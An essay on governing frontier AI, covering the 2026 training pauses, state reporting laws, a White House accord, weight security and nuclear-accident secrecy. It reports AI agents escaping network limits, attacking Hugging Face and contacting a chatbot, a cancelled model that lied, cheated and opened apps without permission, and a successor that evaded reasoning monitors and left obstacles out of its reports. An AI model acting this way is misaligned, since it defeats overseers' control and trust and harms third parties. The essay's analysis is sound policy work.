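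Some work stayed on hold for longer. One large training run restarted on 28 August, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra within days.

The second pause began on 25 September and lasted about four weeks. Five days earlier, an agent in a closed training environment had got around the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. An automated monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. This was much faster than in July, when OpenAI took a week to discover what its agents had done to Hugging Face. OpenAI nevertheless halted training, testing and tool use for its latest models and abandoned the affected training run, but it kept ChatGPT on sale throughout the pause.

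Hours before announcing the second pause, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal government websites during the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) also reports that President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". So a private company stopped its own training when the president did not want the industry to slow down. Under state control, the decision would have been his. Another president might have been more cautious, but this example counts against expecting a government to be more careful than a company.

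A few days later OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks, as Gangwar writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, told The Wall Street Journal that the model fell short of the company's standards, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

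On 23 October OpenAI announced that it had resumed training after tightening security and barring internet access (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the new offline environments. The company had its strongest models attack them, and the models found new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate.

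OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and its safety document, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation and less than four weeks after announcing that training had resumed. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines the card in detail. OpenAI applied its strongest safeguards so far and tightened the model's rules on refusing dangerous requests. On most alignment tests, though, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. It was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes the other results harder to trust.

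Between September and November, OpenAI improved its containment and monitoring much more clearly than it improved the model's alignment. The comparisons are with GPT-6, so they don't show how much GPT-6.2 improved on the cancelled GPT-6.1. Mowshowitz, who already thought GPT-6 Astra badly aligned, argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, since models are becoming more capable and the tests more misleading. If a model only has to be about as well aligned as the last one sold, a company can meet that standard with every release while alignment remains inadequate for the risk.

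### Anthropic's dropped commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety rules, once committed the company to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outran its ability to control them. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's stated reason was that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace.

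This is the racing problem as one of the racers sees it, and the argument may well be right. But a company that simply did not want to lose ground would argue the same thing, and outsiders cannot tell from the argument alone which motive is behind it. OpenAI's conduct later in the year is a partial test. It paused alone for about six weeks in total and still released a more capable model in November, so a leading developer can evidently survive a short pause. Anthropic's old commitment could have set the company back much further, because it could have required a pause of any length if Anthropic had not found a way to control its models.

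Anthropic did slow some of its work even without the commitment. 北京商报 reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability after the summer's escapes and paused non-essential training. But when OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might call for one. That claim is hard to reconcile with the incidents it had just disclosed, because the testing partner's mistake explains how Claude could reach real servers but not why it attacked what it found there.

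The February decision matters for the comparison mainly because Anthropic could make it alone. Under light regulation, a developer that has promised to pause can withdraw the promise just when keeping it is about to become expensive. OpenAI's policy led to a pause in August, but OpenAI wrote that policy and can rewrite it. A legal duty would be harder to drop, and it would also address Anthropic's objection because it would bind competitors too.

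### How far the market rewards safety

Defenders of private development reply that unsafe companies lose customers, face lawsuits and damage their reputations. The events of 2026 give this some support. GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to handle complex work with less human help, but few businesses would pay for an assistant that deceives its users and opens applications without permission, so OpenAI had good commercial reasons to cancel it. Within about five weeks of OpenAI's admission, Alabama's attorney general had also subpoenaed the company, and other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve documents.

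Concern for its reputation may also have helped. Two companies that Claude had affected noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Anthropic could have kept quiet, but it presumably judged that disclosure would hurt it less than being found out later. Some states also require developers to report incidents, which gives them another reason to disclose.

All three incentives work best on harm that is visible and moderate in size. Customers could not see the tests in which the agents escaped, and they will struggle to notice that GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes leaves out obstacles it knows about. A lawsuit can take no more from a company than the company is worth, so liability gives it little extra reason to avoid a disaster costing many times that. After a full loss of control, there might be no courts left to hear the case. In the leaked prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned investors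 that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion. An investor can reasonably buy such shares, because most of the loss in a catastrophe would fall on other people.

At the end of September Sam Altman said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". This is less clear evidence that safety can come before money than it first appears, because his words fit two interpretations. He may have expected investors to pay less for shares in a company with recent safety failures, in which case the stock market was rewarding caution. Or he may have expected public shareholders to make cautious decisions harder, and wanted to settle those decisions before the company listed. The second interpretation would count against private development, at least where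 shareholders have real power, which Anthropic's share structure largely denies them.

Either way, OpenAI gave up less by delaying than it seems, because it was reportedly seeking its $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Private investors want a return as much as public shareholders do, so the pressure for revenue remained. OpenAI also did not slow its sales effort. That same week, while its frontier training was paused, it presented a range of products designed to make AI more persistent and independent. A month earlier, it had listed its agents' persistence on seemingly impossible tasks among the causes of the attack on Hugging Face.

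## Reporting laws and outside scrutiny of private developers

Customers, courts and investors can punish a developer only for what they find out about, and three states have passed laws requiring developers to tell them more. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, signed an amendment to it in March 2026. The amended text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* followed in July. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so only California's was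 in force during the accidents of 2026.

### What the three laws require

The three laws share most of their wording. They apply to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. They put most of the duties on "large" developers, defined as those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the result a de facto national standard because the leading developers operate in all three states.

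The laws cover "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. This definition covers loss of control and some misuse. It mostly leaves out a small group using an obedient model to take power, because the group would be overseeing the model closely. All three laws also exempt lawful activity of the federal government.

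A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The framework describes how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests models against them, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased weights and manages the risk from models it uses internally. When the company releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It may black out trade secrets and anything that would harm security if published.

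Each developer decides what goes into its framework. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A company that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty, but it may rewrite the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A promise like Anthropic's old commitment to pause would therefore bind a company only until it rewrote its framework.

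| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after having reason to believe it happened | 72 hours after having reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
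| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

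New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a statement naming their main owners. Neither law lets officials reject a statement because they think a model is dangerous, so the requirement does not work as a safety licence. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

California and Illinois protect employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or their managers about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must set up an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to those who use it and show the complaints to officers and directors every quarter. If an employee in California sues and shows that speaking up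 contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Illinois also amended its general whistleblower law to cover any employee who in good faith discloses a breach of the AI act. That clause doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure, so it might protect an employee who goes to a journalist, whom California's SB 53 does not protect.

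Illinois's main addition to California's model is a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and examines the company's internal controls. The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. But *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, makes clear that the audit checks companies against their own standards, so a company that fully followed a weak framework would pass.

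Stricter versions of these laws failed. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a tougher predecessor of SB 53. The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 forbade developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amended act dropped this ban. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that across the states the most ambitious bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored what the industry was already doing became law.

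The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers to reduce risks as well as describe them. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must test it, mitigate those risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission can demand access to the model and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines run up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers in August 2026. The duties apply to models on the European market, so they probably would not cover a research prototype that a company never meant to release, like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

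### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company leaders as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

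The accord describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. A committee of independent directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

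As a list of good practices, this is better than the state laws in some ways. It calls for outside auditors more than a year before Illinois will require them, and it covers training, when several of the year's accidents happened. A team at OpenAI whose only job was to check that its monitors were running where they should might well have noticed in the spring that they were not running on the hacking tests.

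The accord is weak on enforcement because it creates no regulatory requirements, though it mentions that writing its measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. Amodei, a signatory, and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, already disagree about how much the accord settles. Amodei called it only "a start", Basu reports, while Sacks declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. State law may incidentally make the accord slightly enforceable, since a developer that falsely claimed to have put its controls in place could be breaking SB 53's ban on misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

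The accord is at least public. In August the leading developers met officials at the White House to clear up confusion about how the government would regulate frontier models. Nolan (2026) covered the outcome in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. Because the rulebook is private, outsiders cannot check whether companies follow it.

### Bills in Congress

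The administration has tried to discourage state laws without replacing them. Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, threatened to withhold federal funding from states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Colorado, Utah and Texas rolled back or narrowed their legislation, but California, New York and Illinois went ahead with theirs.

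Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. It would override state laws on AI development for three years and put much of the three states' regime into federal law. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

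In principle, two federal audits a year would be better than one in Illinois and none elsewhere. But no state could tighten its rules on AI development for three years. How much that matters depends on how soon AGI arrives and whether Congress would act in the meantime. Congress's record so far is not encouraging.

Senate negotiators have discussed a much stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters account of the talks between Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The power to block releases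 would take the United States past light regulation and into a milder form of state control, though developers would remain privately owned.

By mid-September the senators had published no text and had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Who runs the tests may matter more than the power to block, because an official who depends on the developer's own tests will seldom have grounds to block anything. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. By 29 September, the day of the accord, the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Congress has passed neither the House proposal nor the Senate one.

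### How the accidents of 2026 became public

If reporting laws and voluntary promises work, outsiders should learn about accidents while the information is still useful. The table covers the main incidents and revelations of 2026.

| What came out | Who made it public first |
|---|---|
| The break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, the victim. OpenAI said five days later that its agents were responsible |
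| Claude models' entry into other organisations' systems (four cases by September) | Anthropic |
| A Meta model's hacking of a third party's system | Meta |
| OpenAI agents' unexpected behaviour on federal websites | OpenAI |
| An OpenAI agent's contact with a public chatbot during training | OpenAI |
| Deceptive behaviour by GPT-6.1 Astra in internal tests | OpenAI, after cancelling the model |
| Executives' dismissal of warnings about poor monitoring at OpenAI | Employees, through The New York Times |

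Developers were the first to disclose five of the seven incidents, a better record than a cynical view would have predicted. Two of the companies affected by Claude would not otherwise have known. But the sample is biased because it excludes any incidents that developers noticed and kept to themselves.

The two exceptions are probably the most informative items in the table. OpenAI could not have disclosed the Hugging Face breach first, because it did not know about it. But it had known about the employees' warnings for months, and the public learned of them only because employees talked to reporters. The companies were fairly open about what their models had done, but OpenAI was much less open about its managers' decisions, which outsiders need to know about to judge whether another accident is likely.

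No item on the list is known to have become public through a legally required report. Developers may have filed reports with the state that the public can't see, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law. California's Office of Emergency Services will start publishing yearly summaries in 2027, but only in anonymised and aggregated form.

SB 53 also may not have required a report on any of these incidents. All three states define a critical safety incident narrowly. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts, which in practice means dozens of casualties or a billion dollars of damage. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt at Hugging Face. The best argument for a legal duty to report would rest on a clause about models that use deception to subvert their developer's controls or monitoring. That clause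 applies only outside tests designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI's tests were designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so lawyers could argue for or against a duty to report.

The definition has a bigger gap for theft. Unauthorised access to model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service could copy the weights of the most capable model in the world, and the developer would have no duty under these laws to report the theft as an incident until somebody was hurt, which might be a year later.

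Under a wider definition, the difference between the states' deadlines could have mattered in July. If the count had started on the day OpenAI's security staff found the intruding agents, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report to officials by about 8 July, before the break-in at Hugging Face. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen around 20 July, a week after the break-in. But even the officials who received the earlier report would have had no power to stop the tests.

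The parts of SB 53 that inform the public would not have helped much either. A company must publish a report on a model when releasing it, but the prototype in the Hugging Face attack was never going to be released. Any assessment of the risk from using it internally would have gone to the state in confidence. SB 53 protected the two employees who warned OpenAI's executives, provided that their jobs and the danger they described met its definitions. But it did not require the executives to act on the warning.

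### What outside evaluators can see

People with access to a company's private material can learn things that no published report contains. On 20 October 2026 METR, one of the two organisations that had examined the Hugging Face attack, published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's evidence included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report.

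METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk. The withheld examples led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

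This reassurance is worrying because limited capability protects people only until the next big improvement, and Anthropic's claim was already three months old when the review appeared. The withheld examples also reflected badly on the monitoring, so someone who had read only the public version would have trusted it too much. One review isn't enough to show that redactions usually hide bad news, and Anthropic may have had good security reasons for these. Still, the state laws allow similar redactions, and lawmakers presumably hoped that the public versions would be enough to judge by.

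METR's question, whether the risk assessment's conclusion was true, was also harder than the one an Illinois auditor will have to answer. An auditor can report that a company complied if it wrote the assessment its framework promised, on time and with the right signatures. Such an audit can catch a company that ignores its own rules, which would have been useful at OpenAI in the spring, but not one whose rules and methods cannot detect the danger.

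Reviews like METR's depend on the developer's cooperation. No American law required Anthropic to show METR the withheld examples, and OpenAI decided how much of the Hugging Face incident METR and Redwood Research could study. An evaluator may also worry that the company won't invite it back if it pushes too hard. Illinois will remove part of this problem by requiring audits and giving auditors a right to the documents they need, but the company will still choose its auditor.

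Rival companies can also check each other. Anyone with a paid account can test a competitor's released model, and developers routinely do this to see how their own compares. Deeper tests need the competitor's cooperation. In mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own alignment tests on each other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and both published the results. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help simulated users with harmful requests, but it judged OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to be at least as well aligned as its own models overall. OpenAI found that Claude models often refused to answer factual questions when they were unsure, which reduced their errors but made them less useful.

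A rival developer has expertise that few regulators can match and a commercial reason to look for faults. It also has reasons to exaggerate them, or to be lenient with a company that will test its models in turn. Anthropic published a result favourable to a competitor, which suggests that these incentives are manageable, at least when both sides agree to the testing. A more serious limitation is that rivals see only what a company has released, and the most dangerous model of 2026 so far was an unreleased prototype. Still, a centralised project would have no domestic rival, so it would lose this check completely.

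### Disclosure without the power to stop a release

Critics of reporting laws may object that a developer can comply with all of them and still release a dangerous model. It can publish a framework, test the model, report truthfully that the results are bad and put the model on sale the same day. If the framework forbids that, the developer can amend the framework or pay the penalty. California's maximum penalty is $1 million, while OpenAI was seeking $30 billion from investors in September.

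GPT-6.2 Astra is close to an example of disclosure failing to correct a developer's mistake. OpenAI disclosed in its own safety document the ways the model was worse than its predecessor, and outside commentators criticised these regressions, but the model stayed on sale. It is not a clear example because OpenAI may have been right to release it.

Defenders of reporting laws can reply that disclosure allows everyone else to act. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI only after the company had admitted what its agents did. The White House accord was a response to the same run of disclosed failures, and the Senate negotiators would have found it harder to argue for a blocking power if the failures had stayed secret. A duty to disclose is also harder to abuse than a blocking power, which a government could use against a safe model because its developer had annoyed the president. The fight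 over Anthropic's military contract makes that worry plausible. Judicial review, as in the Senate proposal, would reduce the danger, though a company might lose months of sales before it won its case.

The reply is convincing for accidents that leave time to respond. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had time to improve its monitoring, and by September it was catching an escape within minutes. The reply is much less convincing for the first AGI that people cannot correct or switch off, because the report would arrive after the only decision that mattered. In that case, somebody other than the developer needs the power to say no beforehand, as well as the kind of access METR had. An official who could block a release but saw only the published documents would have overestimated Anthropic's monitoring, like everyone else.

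The state laws are useful only while AGI developers are private. New York and Illinois define a developer as an individual, a company or some other nongovernmental organisation, so an AGI project run by the federal government would not owe them a safety framework, incident report or audit. California's SB 53 could stop applying while a developer is still private, because it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal agency. A company that signed a government contract requiring secrecy could therefore lose some of its duties to disclose.

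## Secrecy: safer model weights, slower correction of errors

A government has a good reason to require secrecy in a contract with an AI developer, because secrecy can make theft of the model's weights less likely and the developer cannot take back stolen weights. But secrecy can also make an alignment failure more likely to go unnoticed, because people need information to find mistakes in a model or in how its developer tests it.

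### What it takes to protect the weights

The usual scale for the security of model weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report by a non-profit research organisation. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at frontier AI companies. The report lists 38 ways of stealing weights, including guessing passwords, bribing employees and breaking in with guns, and defines five security levels by the attackers each would probably stop.

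| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor login, regular software updates |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights kept only on servers, security reviews by outsiders |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and the company's own employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
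| 4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors, four layers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a network with no outside connection, supervision of everyone with access, eight layers |

In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that AI labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops. A lab that does this does not meet even level 2.

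The size of a frontier model's weights makes them harder to steal. They take up terabytes, so if the hardware limits outgoing data to 10 kilobytes a second, copying a two-terabyte model takes more than six years. To copy it faster, an attacker would have to bypass the limit, which is why RAND wants it built into hardware, where a software flaw cannot remove it.

RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Its findings suggest that this help is needed because the most capable states may have hacking methods years ahead of public knowledge. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of such attacks they knew about had never become public. A company that prepares only for published attacks will therefore miss many important ones, and the people who know about the unpublished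 attacks are mostly current or former government employees. Level 5 also calls for protection equivalent to what the US government gives its most sensitive secrets.

The experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought that the level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought that no system would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also insisted that a few dozen people at most should have access to the weights, which others found unnecessary or unworkable. So level 5 is a target that informed people chose, and nobody has shown that it would work.

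Since then, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has begun to turn level 5 into requirements for data centres. Its premise is that frontier developers need a standard that reduces their productivity as little as possible. That seems realistic, because researchers who find a security rule intolerable will look for ways around it.

### One project or several

Merging the developers would leave fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. Forethought adds that one large project could spend more on security than any of the companies it replaced, and would probably get the government's best protection. But some of the security risk grows with the number of employees and buildings, so a big enough project could be easier to penetrate than several smaller ones.

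A single project would also be a more tempting target, so foreign states might attack it harder and earlier, before its defences were ready. Forethought cannot tell whether the better defences or the heavier attacks would have the larger effect. It thinks centralising is more likely to keep weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the resources for a serious attempt and would have a stronger motive. Keeping a model from criminals mainly reduces misuse, while keeping it from China would also preserve the American lead, which would leave some time for safety work.

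Government security has a mixed record. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. The Manhattan Project did not tell most of its workers what they were making, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union.

The government could give private developers much of the same protection. Intelligence agencies could warn them of particular attacks, test their defences and sponsor security clearances for their staff. Defence contractors have kept classified material under government rules for decades. Forethought suggests that the government could set a very high security standard and leave the companies to pay for it, since the money they expect to make from AI gives them a strong incentive to comply.

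Isolation is harder to provide, because a company that sells access to a model has to connect it to customers. RAND judged that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The company can keep its unreleased models on an isolated network, which would protect its most advanced work until release. For released models, RAND recommended developing special hardware that answers queries without exposing the weights. Even that would not stop customers from copying some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

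A state project is better protected against theft, mostly because it has no customers. A private developer could gain much the same advantage by keeping its best model off the market, if somebody else paid for the training. Executive Order 14409, the main federal policy on frontier models, does not direct any agency to help developers guard their weights. It covers the security of government networks and critical infrastructure and sets up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws.

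### Ideas are harder to guard than weights

A thief who cannot get the weights may still learn how to make them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the earlier framework to the techniques and know-how behind a model, and identifies 44 ways of stealing them. A developer can keep weights in one place, but know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. A spy may need only a short conversation or a look at someone's screen to steal it.

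Security starts to interfere seriously with finding mistakes when a developer tries to protect its ideas, because it then has to control who talks to whom. Guarding the weights requires less secrecy, since most work with a model does not require reading the whole file. Dozens of safety teams could query the model through a restricted interface while the weights stayed secured, and the developer could still publish an account of every accident.

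The two kinds of secrecy cannot be separated completely, because some accident reports would give away useful ideas. For example, an account of why a training method produced a deceptive model may also explain the method. Still, a developer can usually describe what went wrong without revealing how to reproduce its methods. Nearly all of what OpenAI disclosed about the attack on Hugging Face concerned its agents' behaviour and its monitoring, and a competitor could not use that information to build a better model.

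### Classification and compartments

Classification restricts access to much more than the weights. The US government labels information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the damage that disclosure could do. To read it, a person needs a clearance at that level and a "need to know", meaning their task requires it. Officials divide the most sensitive material into compartments, each with its own list of approved people. Someone with a Top Secret clearance may therefore know nothing about the work in the next office.

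The first problem with secrecy is that it makes replication harder. An outside team cannot repeat an alignment test on a model it does not know exists, and even a cleared team may not get the details of how its colleagues ran the test. Withheld information can change a reviewer's conclusions. When METR reviewed Anthropic, examples that the company had withheld from the public changed METR's opinion of the company's monitoring.

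Compartments also weaken dissent. An engineer who suspects that a test is unsafe can tell a superior, but may be unable to ask a colleague in another compartment whether the same thing has happened there. Without that evidence, the engineer has only a suspicion to justify a delay. The two OpenAI employees whose warnings executives brushed aside were eventually able to reach the public through a newspaper, but on a classified project, talking to a reporter in the same way could be a crime.

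Secrecy nearly caused a nuclear accident during the Manhattan Project. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge did not know what they were purifying, so they did not know that storing too much of it together could start a chain reaction. Some of their superiors knew how much uranium a bomb needed, but not that a much smaller quantity would be dangerous in water. A visiting scientist from Los Alamos noticed the danger. Feynman then persuaded the army to make an exception to its secrecy rules and let him explain the physics to the people running the plant, who redesigned it.

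Organisations can fail this way without classification. OpenAI's leaders missed the significance of the agents' message board in July, although they were free to ask the team that had seen it in use in May. If the information had been compartmented, they would have had to suspect there was something to learn and get permission before asking.

Officials also have an incentive to classify too much, because a leak can end their careers but they are seldom punished for classifying a document that should have been public. A state project would therefore probably keep its accidents secret along with its weights, even though only the weights need that much protection.

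### Chernobyl and Three Mile Island

Nuclear power offers the best-known evidence on how secrecy affects learning from accidents. In 1975 an accident damaged a reactor at the Leningrad nuclear plant. The reactor was an RBMK, the same type used at Chernobyl. In this Soviet design, extra steam in the core could speed up the nuclear reaction, so a small rise in power could lead to further rises. According to *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the operating staff at Chernobyl did not know the nature and causes of the Leningrad accident. Some experts consider the Leningrad accident a precursor to the one at Chernobyl.

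The RBMK also had a flaw in the rods used to shut it down. Each rod had a length of graphite hanging below the part that absorbed neutrons. When operators lowered a fully raised rod, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction there briefly sped up. On 26 April 1986, during a test at Chernobyl, operators had raised almost all the rods of a reactor that was already unstable. The advisory group thinks that lowering them in the emergency shutdown probably made the power surge destructive.

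Soviet secrecy then misled the outside experts. At an IAEA meeting in Vienna that August, the Soviet delegation blamed operators who had broken the rules and did not mention the flaw in the rods. The advisory group found this account plausible and repeated much of it. Other analysts tried to reproduce the accident, and some had trouble matching the published power surge, so they looked for a missing cause. Western analysts appear to have been the first to suggest the rods publicly, and Soviet experts acknowledged the effect in 1987. By 1992 the advisory group had shifted much of the blame from the operators to the design, and it found that some of the operators' supposed violations had not broken any rule. By trying to reproduce the accident, analysts corrected the official account despite having poor data, but only after the disaster had happened.

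It is less clear how much of this was due to secrecy. The advisory group blames a lack of communication between the organisations that ran the plants, and does not name classification as the cause. *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record*, a blog post that appears to quote a history book, reports that Soviet power reactors had at least thirteen serious accidents before Chernobyl, and that the state kept information about them even from the industry's managers and operators. The post is a weaker source than the IAEA, but it fits what the advisory group found about Leningrad.

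Staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered the flaw in the rods in 1983, and the chief design engineer did inform the other RBMK plants. He said he would change the design but did not, and the plants never adopted the precautions he recommended. Many people apparently believed the dangerous conditions would never occur. Openness alone would not have been enough, because the plants received the warning and ignored it.

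Part of a reactor core melted on 28 March 1979 at Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania plant that a private utility ran under a federal licence. A valve had stuck open, and the operators misunderstood their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, which published its findings in October and criticised the utility, the reactor's manufacturer and the federal regulator. By the end of the year, American nuclear utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and circulates lessons from accidents and near misses. In the foreword to the Chernobyl report, the IAEA's director general contrasts the far-reaching measures that followed Three Mile Island with the Soviet Union's failure to act on the accident's lessons.

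Before the accident, though, the American system had failed in much the same way as the Soviet one. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open in a reactor by the same manufacturer, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had made a similar mistake. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in an internal memo that the result could have been much worse at full power. The warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island, although no law kept it secret. The Americans were better at finding out afterwards what had gone wrong. Kemeny's commission could obtain the memo and publish it within months of the accident, whereas the Soviet Union took more than a year to admit the flaw in the rods.

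Even this difference may have had causes other than secrecy. The Soviet Union had no free press or independent courts, and its nuclear regulator was weak. The reactors also differed greatly. Three Mile Island's strong containment building held in most of the radioactive material, so Americans were investigating a much smaller disaster.

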